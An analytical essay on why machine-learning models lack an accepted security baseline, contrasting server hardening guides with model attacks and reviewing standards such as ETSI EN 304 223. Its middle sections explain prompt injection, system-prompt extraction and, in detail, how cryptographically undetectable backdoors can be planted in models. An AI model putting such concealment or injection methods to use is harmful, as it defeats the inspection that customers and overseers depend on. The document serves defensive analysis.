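# Security baselines for machine-learning models: why none is accepted and what one would need to specify

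## What a security baseline is and how it works for servers

A security baseline is a published minimum set of security requirements that every system of a given kind must meet. Operating systems, databases, web servers and network equipment have had such baselines for more than two decades. Most are hardening guides. Hardening means changing a system's settings and removing unneeded functions so that attackers have fewer ways to attack it. A hardening guide lists each setting, its required value and a way to check it. An administrator who sets up a web server can download the guide for that product, apply it, and run a scanner to find settings that still differ from it.

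Banks use machine-learning models to flag fraudulent payments, and companies let them write code and operate other software. Yet there is no generally accepted list of the settings or test results that a secure model must have, and no agreed limit on how many attacks may succeed before a model is unfit to deploy. The server guides are the obvious pattern for such a list, so the details of how they work matter.

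### Who writes the guides

Quinn and Heiserman (2026), in *National Checklist Program for IT Products*, trace the need for hardening guides to the way vendors ship software. Vendors often leave restrictive settings off so that a product works for as many customers as possible, which means that many products are open to attack as installed. Their paper is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps a public repository of guides. They treat "checklist", "hardening guide", "benchmark", "baseline" and "security technical implementation guide" as names for the same kind of document. (In machine learning, confusingly, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.)

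Two organizations write the guides that most administrators encounter. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) released its first Benchmark in 2000 and now offers more than 100, covering over 25 product families. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), part of the US Defense Department, publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs).

CIS works by open consensus. Anyone may join the online community for a product, and members include subject experts, technical writers and vendors. A small group settles the scope, then writes and tests a draft. CIS then invites the wider community to try the draft, and members debate the recommendations in tickets and discussion threads. The CIS lead and the experts review the comments and revise the text. The final review lasts two weeks on average, and CIS publishes once the community agrees.

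DISA keeps more of the decision to itself. Under its *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025), a vendor that wants a STIG for its product must first persuade the agency that the Defense Department needs one. DISA then sends a template of general requirements for that class of technology. The vendor completes ten of them within two weeks as a trial, and later drafts are due within 30, 60 and 90 days of DISA's go-ahead. For every requirement, the vendor must give one of four answers: an administrator can configure the product to comply, the product always complies, the product cannot comply, or the requirement does not apply. A DISA specialist tests the checks and fixes on the product, and a senior official approves the guide. DISA publishes only the requirements that an administrator can configure. It withholds the rest, including any the product cannot meet, to protect the vendor's proprietary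 information, but shows them on request to the officials who decide whether a system may run.

Both bodies revise their guides continually. Users who disagree with a setting in a CIS Benchmark can open a ticket, and CIS includes the objections it accepts in the next release. For Windows, it promises to cover each new version within 90 days. DISA issues updates in batches, and its *General Cyber Exchange Announcements* list a quarterly release in July 2024 with new versions of the guides for the Apache web server and for Tomcat, a server that runs Java applications. The log in NIST's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Ver 2, Rel 9 Checklist Details* (2023) has well over a dozen entries between October 2023 and December 2025, though many record only repaired links or replaced files.

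US federal agencies have to use a guide from NIST's repository where one exists, but they may deviate from it. Quinn and Heiserman call a guide a starting point and ask organisations to record each deviation, the reason for it, and their acceptance of the risk.

### One rule taken apart

Secure Shell (SSH) is the usual way to log in to a Linux server over a network, and root is the account with unlimited rights on that server. One well-known rule forbids anyone to log in over SSH directly as root. Tenable's *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled* reproduces the CIS version. ATO Pathways' *Disable SSH Root Login* carries the version from ComplianceAsCode, an open-source library of such rules. Put together, they have these parts:

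| Part | SSH root login |
|---|---|
| Setting | `PermitRootLogin`, in the SSH server's configuration |
| Default | `prohibit-password`: root may log in with a cryptographic key but not with a password |
| Required value | `no` |
| Reason | Administrators log in under their own names, so the records show who did what; attackers lose a direct route to guessing root's password |
| Check | Read the value in force; any value other than `no` is a failure |
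| Fix | Write `PermitRootLogin no` above any entry that would override it |
| Severity | Medium |

DISA sets strict rules for drafting some of these parts. Authors write "must" and never "should". A check may not change anything on the system, and it ends with a sentence stating which result is a "finding", DISA's word for a failure. A fix must leave the system in the same state however many times someone runs it. DISA grades severity in three categories according to what happens if the setting is wrong. Exploiting a category I weakness leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Category II weaknesses, labelled "medium", could lead to such a loss, and category III covers anything that weakens the protections against one.

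Even a one-word setting can cause problems. Red Hat has a support article for customers who can no longer log in as root after applying the CIS Benchmark. Some change the value back to `yes` in the main configuration file and still cannot log in. On recent versions of Red Hat's Linux, the step that disables root login writes to a separate file, the one shown in Datadog's *Disable SSH Root Login*. SSH reads that file first and uses the first value it finds, so editing the main file has no effect. Because of problems like this, publishers of these guides tell users to try them on a test machine first.

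CIS reduces the problem by sorting its rules into profiles. An organisation can adopt Level 1 rules quickly without hurting performance or getting in the way of work. Level 2 rules are for places where security matters more than convenience, and they can do harm if applied carelessly. Another profile contains the recommendations from the corresponding STIG.

### Machine-readable checks and compliance scores

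The guides vary widely in length. The CIS Benchmark for Tomcat 10 has 21 rules at Level 1 (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, 2026). Guides for operating systems are far longer. *Hardening with Scapolite* (Stöckle, Grobauer and colleagues, 2022) mentions some with more than 350 rules, and Tenable's *DISA Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 STIG v2r7* (2026), a file for the company's scanner, contains about 447 items. ComplianceAsCode's *Rules Related To 'openssh'* has dozens of entries for SSH alone. They include one rule to install the SSH server and another to remove it, because each profile uses only some of the collection's rules.

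The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a family of file formats that lets a scanner check the 447 items, so that nobody has to do it by hand. One format, XCCDF, holds the text of the rules and the profiles. Another, OVAL, holds the checks. An OVAL check identifies a place to look, such as a line in a file or a key in the Windows registry, and describes the state that the scanner should find there. The scanner compares the actual state with the expected one and returns true or false. For a compliance check, "true" means that the system conforms. The expected state can be a range, so if a rule demands passwords of at least 15 characters, a system that requires 20 passes.

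Stöckle and colleagues complain that SCAP guides usually contain checks but not fixes. Administrators then write their own scripts to apply the settings, and they have to make each local change to a rule separately in every script and check. At Siemens, where two of the paper's four authors work, guide writers keep each rule in a single file, and software generates both the fix and the check from it. Each test of a guide runs on a fresh virtual machine. It checks the untouched system, applies the settings, checks again, undoes the settings, and checks once more. A rule that still passes after the undo step needs a closer look, since either the undo or the check may have failed.

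A scan produces a score that is easy to misread. OpenSCAP's *OSCAP Scan Result*, a sample report from an open-source scanner, covers a Red Hat workstation checked against the CIS Level 1 profile in March 2023. It lists 119 passes, 3 failures and 99 results under "other", with a score of 74.99 out of 100. XCCDF's default method averages the rules within each group and then averages the groups, which would explain why the score differs from both the share of all rules that passed (54 per cent) and the share of passes among rules that either passed or failed (98 per cent). The 99 "other" results are not all harmless. On at least four medium-severity rules about passwords and dormant accounts, the scanner tried to apply the fix but lacked permission. The report counts only two medium-severity failures, so at least two of those four rules must be under "other".

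A compliance score measures how closely a system matches a list, which gives a minimum that anyone can verify, but it does not measure the probability that an attack will fail. Konala and colleagues checked scripts that set up Tomcat and the database MongoDB against the CIS rules. Human-written scripts met between 23 and 43 per cent of the rules, while scripts from the best AI model, which had the rules in its instructions, met 95 to 100 per cent. The team still warns that compliance with a framework does not guarantee security. DISA likewise says, in the disclaimer that NIST reprints with the Red Hat guide, that applying every setting will not necessarily make a system "100 percent secure".

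### Settings, controls and principles

People also use "baseline" for documents that contain no settings. The best-known are NIST's control baselines. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a standard requires, such as encrypting stored data or training staff. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls, and its companion, 800-53B, lists a minimum set of them for each of three classes of system.

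The classes come from an older federal standard, FIPS 199, which grades systems by how much harm a breach would do. An organisation rates the loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability separately, as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings determines which set of controls applies. A public web page with opening hours may be rated low, while a system that dispatches ambulances would be rated high because of its availability rating alone.

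One rule in the OpenSCAP report shows how a control relates to a setting. A control in 800-53 requires organisations to disable accounts that nobody has used for some time, and NIST lets each organisation decide how long. The corresponding Red Hat rule is labelled with that control's number and sets `INACTIVE=30`, which disables an account 30 days after its password expires. A scanner can test the rule, but it can't test the control until someone has chosen the number of days. Controls on training or staffing have no setting on the machine for a scanner to check, so an assessor has to examine documents and interview people.

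Principles are even vaguer. "Give each account only the rights it needs" is good advice, but two organisations can both claim to follow it while configuring the same server in opposite ways. Principles can guide a designer, but they are too general for any system to clearly fail them. The difference matters to anyone who buys or approves a system, because a supplier can truthfully claim to meet a "baseline" of any of these kinds.

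NIST also uses overlays, which are sets of controls adapted from a general baseline to one kind of system or use. An overlay adds controls, drops those that make no sense for that case, and explains how to apply the rest. There is one for industrial control systems, for example, because a controller that runs a pump cannot simply lock out its operator after a few mistyped passwords. When a single organisation makes such changes for itself, this is usually called tailoring; an overlay saves a group of organisations from each doing the same work. NIST is now drafting overlays for AI systems.

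### Models and the attacks on them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. During training, software adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples well enough. A large model has billions of weights. During inference, the computer combines an input with the trained weights to produce an output.

A predictive model outputs a score, a class or a forecast. A fraud detector, for example, takes the details of a payment and returns a score for how suspicious it looks. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images, code or other content. An agent is a generative model connected to tools that let it act on other systems, for instance by sending email, running programs or changing files.

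Machine-learning models run on ordinary computers, so part of their security is ordinary server security. Quinn and Heiserman include AI systems, and the hardware and software beneath them, among the products that should have hardening guides. The software that serves a model over a network has settings like any other server. But attackers can also target the model's own behaviour without exploiting a fault in the server.

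In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output. For example, a thief might split a stolen sum into payments that the fraud detector scores as normal. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data, or with a pre-trained model that others build on, so that the resulting model misbehaves. A poisoned model may work correctly until it receives an input that the attacker chose in advance.

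Extraction means copying a model, or recovering its training data, by querying it. The attacker does not need access to the file that holds the weights, and can train an imitation on enough queries and answers. Membership inference has the narrower aim of working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, finding that a person's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

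Prompt injection is text placed in a generative model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The text may be in a web page or email that the model reads for a user, so the user may not see it. An agent can carry out the instructions, so the consequences go beyond a bad answer.

### Why a list of settings works for a server

A server product has a finite number of settings. Its developers created each one, named it and documented its effect, so people writing a guide can go through them and decide which matter for security. A vendor filling in DISA's template also has to respond to every requirement, including any that no setting can satisfy.

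The right values are usually known in advance because they follow from how the software works. Setting `PermitRootLogin` to `no` blocks direct root login wherever it is in force, so there is no need to attack many servers to estimate how often it works. Other values rest on judgement. The Red Hat rule on maximum password age sets 365 days in the CIS profile, and a note beside it gives 60 days as the Defense Department's figure and 180 as enough for many environments. Experts could disagree over these numbers, but each guide sets one, and a scanner can enforce any of them.

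A check gives a yes or a no, and the answer is generally the same for everyone who runs it on the same system. However, testers at Siemens repeatedly found that CIS's own scanner failed machines that complied with one rule, because the scanner checked that a setting was unconfigured while the written rule required it to be off. Anyone can settle such a dispute by comparing the configuration with the written rule. The testers recorded the false alarm so that nobody would have to investigate it again.

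Finally, one list fits many installations, since every copy of a given release has the same settings with the same meanings. Quinn and Heiserman observe that settings rarely change much from one release to the next, so authors can carry most rules forward and retire the few that no longer apply. But differences in use multiply the work. Three levels of sensitivity and two roles, client and server, make six versions of a guide to test, and Siemens has a scheme with up to 27 levels in theory. The Defense Department can standardise its equipment and demand strict values, but a civilian agency that copies all of them may break things it needs. It can instead test the settings one at a time, keep those that work, and record its reasons for changing the others.

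## Why the server method does not carry over to a model

A hardening guide works because programmers wrote the behaviour it controls. When an administrator sets `PermitRootLogin` to `no`, the SSH server runs code that refuses root logins. Nobody wrote equivalent code in a machine-learning model. Its behaviour and many of its weaknesses are spread across its weights, which have no names or documentation.

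### No setting turns an attack off

An image classifier is a simple example of the problem. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained one in the usual way on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It labelled 95 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with a method that calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the model's error, shifts the values in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. No value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference people often cannot see. The model's accuracy on the altered pictures fell to zero.

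An auditor who checked that system's configuration would have found nothing wrong. An operator can limit how many queries each user sends or hide the model's confidence scores, which may slow an attacker down, but neither changes how the model responds to an altered picture.

Prompt injection has a different cause, but it also has no setting that turns it off. The operator of a chatbot gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and the user's text follows in the same stream of words. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the attack to models' inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. In 2023 this weakness let someone extract the whole system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its secret codename, "Sydney".

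Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers add filters and train the models to prioritize the system prompt, but attackers keep finding ways past both.

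A model's resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A server scanner returns "pass" or "fail" for root login, but a tester of prompt injection can only report how often a given set of attacks succeeded, and someone still has to decide what success rate is acceptable.

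### Inspection may not find a backdoor

When there is no setting to read, an expert can still examine the model itself, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that this will reveal a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker has prepared but work normally on all others.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor, each hiding it from a different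 kind of inspector.

One backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The firm adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor takes over. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the original model decides nearly every case. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which it differs from the clean version. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. However, this version does not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's weights. Such a reader might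 notice the check but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to distinguish these numbers from untampered ones, and cryptographers believe that problem is infeasible. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then kept fixed. A second version relies on a different assumption and covers another simple network with one hidden layer.

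These are far simpler than the models companies now deploy. Developers normally adjust the initial random weights throughout training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the fully hidden backdoor could survive that. They call the result a proof of concept. The hidden backdoor also has a practical weakness for the attacker, because its key is added to the input and anyone who sees one application before and after the change can reuse it. The signature version is more durable. The team shows that any network can be rewritten so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged.

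Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes another limit. Many attackers do not control training and can only add falsely labelled examples to the data, so the backdoor works only if the model learns the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together; when it was cryptographically hard, neither exceeded chance. But the proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which a customer with a newly delivered model and no suspicions lacks. It also concerns reconstructing a backdoor rather than detecting one.

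A baseline therefore cannot depend on an inspector verifying, for every model, that it contains no backdoor. It can require evidence of how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed method. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof also gives little protection when the customer relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the method. Another remedy adds noise to each input and averages the model's answers, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs.

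### One defence can weaken another

Song and colleagues also trained versions of their classifier with defences, including adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 47 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat. They then measured how well membership inference worked. Half of the pictures in this test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attacker was right 57 per cent of the time against the undefended model and almost 76 per cent of the time against the defended one.

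The defended model resisted the attack on 96 per cent of its training pictures but only 47 per cent of new ones, so an attacker can test whether a picture was in the training data by altering it slightly and checking whether the model stays confident. Stronger protection leaked more. When the researchers trained models to withstand changes of 2, 4 and 8 steps, the attacker's accuracy rose from 67 to 72 to 76 per cent. These are worst-case figures for the method, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best for the attacker. All six defences they tried increased the leak, though by different amounts.

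Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, collected the published evidence on such side effects and suggest that most come from two related tendencies of trained models: performing better on the training data than on new data, and memorising individual records. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. This makes membership inference harder but can make evasion easier. It can also make a model look robust when it isn't, because the noise disrupts the calculations used by many common attacks but doesn't stop attacks that work differently. The evidence is mixed, and at least one team found that well-chosen training settings also gave some real robustness.

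Other protective goals conflict too. To recognise stolen copies of a model, some owners plant unusual examples in its training data and later check whether a suspect model reacts to them. Most of these schemes are a form of poisoning, so they only work on a model that is vulnerable to poisoning. Publishing explanations of a model's decisions helps people find unfair treatment, but it also helps attackers copy the model and identify its training records.

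Settings on a server can clash too. If the server locks an account after several failed logins, anyone can lock out its owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. But guide writers can foresee this from the documentation and adjust the rule. With models, such effects usually have to be measured. Duddu and colleagues list 14 pairs of defence and risk that nobody had studied, and they tested two of them. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing these interactions, notes that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them. If a baseline sets one limit for evasion and another for membership inference, its authors need to show that a single model can meet both.

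### One model, many products and several owners

A company could use the same language model in one product that summarises public news and in another that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A hidden instruction that succeeds once in a hundred attempts might spoil a summary in the first product and lose the company money in the second. No limit on attack success rates that is set for the model alone would therefore suit both products.

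The organisations that use models also fear different attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 of them and asked which attack would hurt most. Ten answers named poisoning, six named theft of the model, and two named evasion. A financial company that recommends products worried that someone might corrupt the recommendations, as users had corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A large retailer worried that someone could reverse-engineer its algorithm. Server guides handle such differences with a few profiles. A profile for a model would also have to cover what the model can read, what it can do, and who can write its input.

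Control of a model is also divided. The developer chooses the training data and produces the weights. The host runs the model and decides who can reach it. The deployer puts it into a product, writes the system prompt, and connects documents and tools. One organisation may do all three, but often does not. Of the 28 organisations interviewed, only two built their systems from scratch, while ten bought machine learning as a service. One respondent said the organisation would expect such suppliers "to provide these robust algorithms and platforms".

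The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* says that security obligations differ radically among models that run on a user's own machine, on a company's servers, and at an outside provider. A deployer that rents a model from a provider usually cannot inspect the weights or the training data, and the provider may update the model without notice. The provider does not decide which documents and tools the deployer connects to the model. A vendor can tell DISA that its product always meets a requirement, but no developer of a language model could honestly say that about prompt injection.

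### Where vulnerability identifiers fit and where they don't

Server security also relies on shared names for flaws. *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme as a voluntary, international effort to identify and catalogue vulnerabilities. Each known flaw in a product gets a CVE number, and a separate system scores its severity out of 10. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that lead to such flaws. With these, a scanner can look up a server's software versions and report which known flaws are unpatched.

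The system can work for AI products. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, records a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems. An attacker could use prompt injection to read the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, along with parts of two later series. The flaw's score is 6.4, or medium. An administrator can tell from the version number alone whether a GitLab server is affected, and can fix it by upgrading.

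CWE has an entry for prompt injection too, and CIRCL lists 29 vulnerabilities under it. One is in the product OpsTree REMS, where users could get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. The weakness is the same type as in GitLab, but the loss is different, so the score has to be based on the product.

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, does not fit easily into a CVE entry. Even after the developer trains the model to refuse one wording, another may succeed, so it is hard to say which version fixed the flaw. The same prompt may also work on models from several companies, which *FLARE-AI* identifies as a difficulty in coordinating the response. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The company issues CVE numbers for technical flaws that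 outsiders report in its products and asks people to report problems with a model's behaviour through other channels.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that CVE numbers should be kept for discrete, fixable weaknesses in frameworks and applications. It says that anyone with unrestricted access to a model can extract it, deceive it or poison it, and that a CVE for one model would only restate these properties of machine learning as a class. This approach is sensible for a catalogue meant to get things patched, but it leaves buyers with no standard record of how one model's behaviour compares with another's. AI vendors often take a different approach when they invite reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of their disclosure policies, found that more than 80 per cent of the policies that mention data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks treat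 them as eligible.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reviews existing catalogues of AI weaknesses and concludes that none is widely accepted. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers issue their own identifiers for safety hazards until a central body exists, but acknowledges that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. At the CVE Program's July 2026 conference on AI, participants named gaps in identifiers and in how CVE numbers are assigned, but reached no clear consensus on how far the programme should change, according to its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

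A baseline can still require a deployer to patch every known CVE in the software around a model. Meeting that requirement would show that the software is up to date, but it would show little about how the model responds to an attack.

### What practitioners have reported

The interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues remain the usual starting point, though they now describe an earlier period. All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five reported working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that such an attack "looks futuristic" compared with everyday malware and fraudulent email. Most of the organisations lacked the right tools. The figure is 25 of 28 in the paper's introduction and 22 of 25 in its findings, which exclude three government bodies that did not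 answer satisfactorily. The sample represents industry poorly, because most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields and none was a start-up.

Security analysts in the same study often assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against these attacks because large companies had released them. That assumption may come from experience with servers, where administrators can usually expect a vendor to have tested its product. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) summarises a later study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 per cent had heard of none of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. Appel also finds that research concentrates on evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft.

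Newer surveys are small. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. People with an education in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models (p = 0.035). At the usual threshold of 0.05, the team found no such link for an education in machine learning (p = 0.056). With only 12 people, one or two different answers could change these results.

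*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studies people who use language models in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Nearly all of them recommended having the model look up relevant documents before it answers, to guard against false statements, but only one did this. Some advised keeping the model on the organisation's own servers to prevent data leaks, while using commercial cloud models themselves. The study was not designed to compare how mature each deployment was, so it cannot explain why participants did not follow their own advice. Its findings do suggest that lack of awareness is no longer the main obstacle, at least among security staff. A published minimum might therefore help them more than further advice.

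### Does a model need its own baseline?

Some people doubt that models need anything new. A model runs on servers and reaches users through ordinary software, and many of the worst losses come from ordinary mistakes. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million access tokens in 2026, some of them OpenAI keys in plain text. Rules against storing keys this way long predate chatbots. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) adds that conventional flaws can enable attacks on a model. For instance, a code injection flaw may let someone alter the model's input and so carry out a prompt injection. With two security companies, the Center for Internet Security has written three guides that apply its existing Controls, a general list of safeguards, to language models, to agents, and to the protocol that connects them to tools. The Center promises better security without a new framework and says there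 is "no additional skillset or learning required".

That promise is hard to reconcile with surveys in which many practitioners had not heard of the attacks. The Center for Internet Security itself says that models are not deterministic, and its *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* explains that the guides record where traditional assumptions no longer hold. Its advice includes treating every input as untrusted and preventing indirect prompt injection, which arrives in a document or web page. The advice is good but sets no required value, so an organisation could apply it carefully and still not know whether its model follows one injected instruction in two or one in a thousand. Existing controls belong in any baseline for a model and may be most of what the surrounding software needs, but they do not measure the model's own behaviour.

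A more patient view is that the field is young and will catch up, so today's confusion is weak evidence about what will be possible in twenty years. Siva Kumar and colleagues recall how Microsoft changed after July 2001, when the Code Red worm spread through a single faulty line in its web server. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the practices that grew out of this became its Security Development Lifecycle. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between two versions of its database server. The paper also quotes Nicholas Carlini, who in 2019 compared the study of attacks on models to "crypto pre-Shannon", meaning cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory.

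The field's youth seems to explain some of the gap. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues were still asking for a shared catalogue of attacks on models and a way to track them, and CWE now has an entry for prompt injection. But CIS published its first Benchmark in 2000, a year before Code Red. Server guides could appear before the field matured because the settings already existed. Microsoft could also fix the faulty line of code that Code Red exploited, whereas nobody can identify a line in a model that causes evasion. The result on undetectable backdoors does not depend on the field's age either, because it holds against every efficient detector, including those not yet invented, as long as its cryptographic assumptions hold. Time may bring better training methods and agreed limits, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a setting that turns these weaknesses off.

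The most serious objection to a fixed baseline is that it would make people feel safer than they are. Attackers can read a published list of tests and choose an attack it doesn't cover. A developer can also pass a test with a defense, such as differential privacy, that stops one family of attacks but leaves the model open to another. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though an attacker with the backdoor key can make it misclassify any input. A certificate for that model would be worse than none, because people would stop looking for flaws.

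Server guides face the same complaint, as DISA concedes in its disclaimer. People can also be falsely confident without a baseline. The analysts who assumed that well-known libraries were safe had no certificate and relied on a company's reputation, which doesn't show which attacks anyone tried. A baseline can at least require the supplier to state which attacks were tested, when, and what access the testers had. The objection does hold for a fixed list of tests with a permanent pass, which an author would probably produce by copying the format of a server guide too closely.

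## What the existing standards and guides settle and leave open

A security baseline for models can draw on existing documents. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the standards body ETSI, is a finished European standard better known by its number, EN 304 223. In the United States, NIST (2026) has circulated an outline of its first AI overlay, for organisations that use predictive models. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that supports the EU's AI Act. The Center for Internet Security published its three AI companion guides in April 2026.

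The SSH rule is useful to compare them all against because any value other than `no` fails, so the administrator doesn't have to decide what counts as passing. The equivalent for a model is an acceptance threshold, the measured value that the model must reach before anyone may deploy it.

| Document | Setting or property | Value | Check | Acceptance threshold | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
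| SSH rule in a server guide | `PermitRootLogin` | `no` | Read the value in force | Any other value fails | The guide's publisher |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Resistance to attack; also some concrete items, such as published hashes | None for attacks | Requires testing but specifies no test | None | The system's operator |
| NIST outline for predictive AI | Controls, including metrics for resilience | Only the timing of scans, and only in part | Names kinds of testing, without procedures | Expects one but gives no number | The organisation using the model |
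| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Five groups of threats, plus those to generative AI | None in its scope or principles | Clauses on several kinds of testing | A clause headed "Acceptance criteria" | The provider, within the Act's limits |
| AI companion guides from the Center for Internet Security | Safeguards from its general Controls | None required | None that measures the model's responses | None | The organisation using the guide |

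### A finished standard without numbers

ETSI EN 304 223 has 13 principles that follow a system from design to disposal, each with numbered provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and forbids "must", the word DISA requires. A buyer who cites the standard in a contract needs to check which provisions say "shall" and which say "should".

The standard is clearest about who has to act. Nearly every principle names the roles mainly responsible for it. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses. A bank that trains and runs its own fraud detector is both a developer and a system operator. If it rents a language model for its help desk, the model's maker is the developer and the bank is the system operator, unless the bank also adapts the model.

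Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to a requirement on how a model behaves. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and failures. It does not specify which attacks, how strong, or how many may succeed. The adversarially trained classifier that Song and colleagues tested still mislabelled more than half of the altered pictures. The provision's wording allows one assessor to pass that classifier because it uses a recognised defence, and another to fail it because the defence fails more often than it works.

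Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, weighing considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Each operator therefore decides how much risk to accept. Two banks could both conform even if one tolerated one successful attack in a thousand and the other tolerated one in five. ETSI warns in a later provision that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after operators apply controls.

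ETSI had to write for every kind of system, so it could not set one limit for all of them, but it could have required each operator to write down a limit and the test behind it. Without that requirement, a customer who asks for an operator's records may receive a risk assessment and a list of controls and still not learn how many attacks get through.

The standard takes a similar approach to weaknesses that developers cannot fix. Developers must report these to system operators, who must tell end users. The maker of a language model can therefore meet this provision for prompt injection by warning its customers. Such a warning is more honest than a claim of immunity and lets customers limit what the model can access, but it does not limit the weakness itself.

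An auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on some of the other provisions. For example, developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A customer who downloads the weights can compute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the model may have been poisoned before the developer hashed it.

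Developers and operators must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets. An operator who chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the document with end users. Anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun its evaluations rather than rely on the published results. These provisions would give an assessor useful evidence, though the last one does not specify which evaluations to rerun or what result would rule a model out.

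The requirements on training data are also fairly practical. Developers have to record how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends that the record include at least the source, such as the address of the web page, and the date and time of collection. It expects developers will usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. With such a record, a developer who hears that someone tampered with a page can check whether the training data includes that page.

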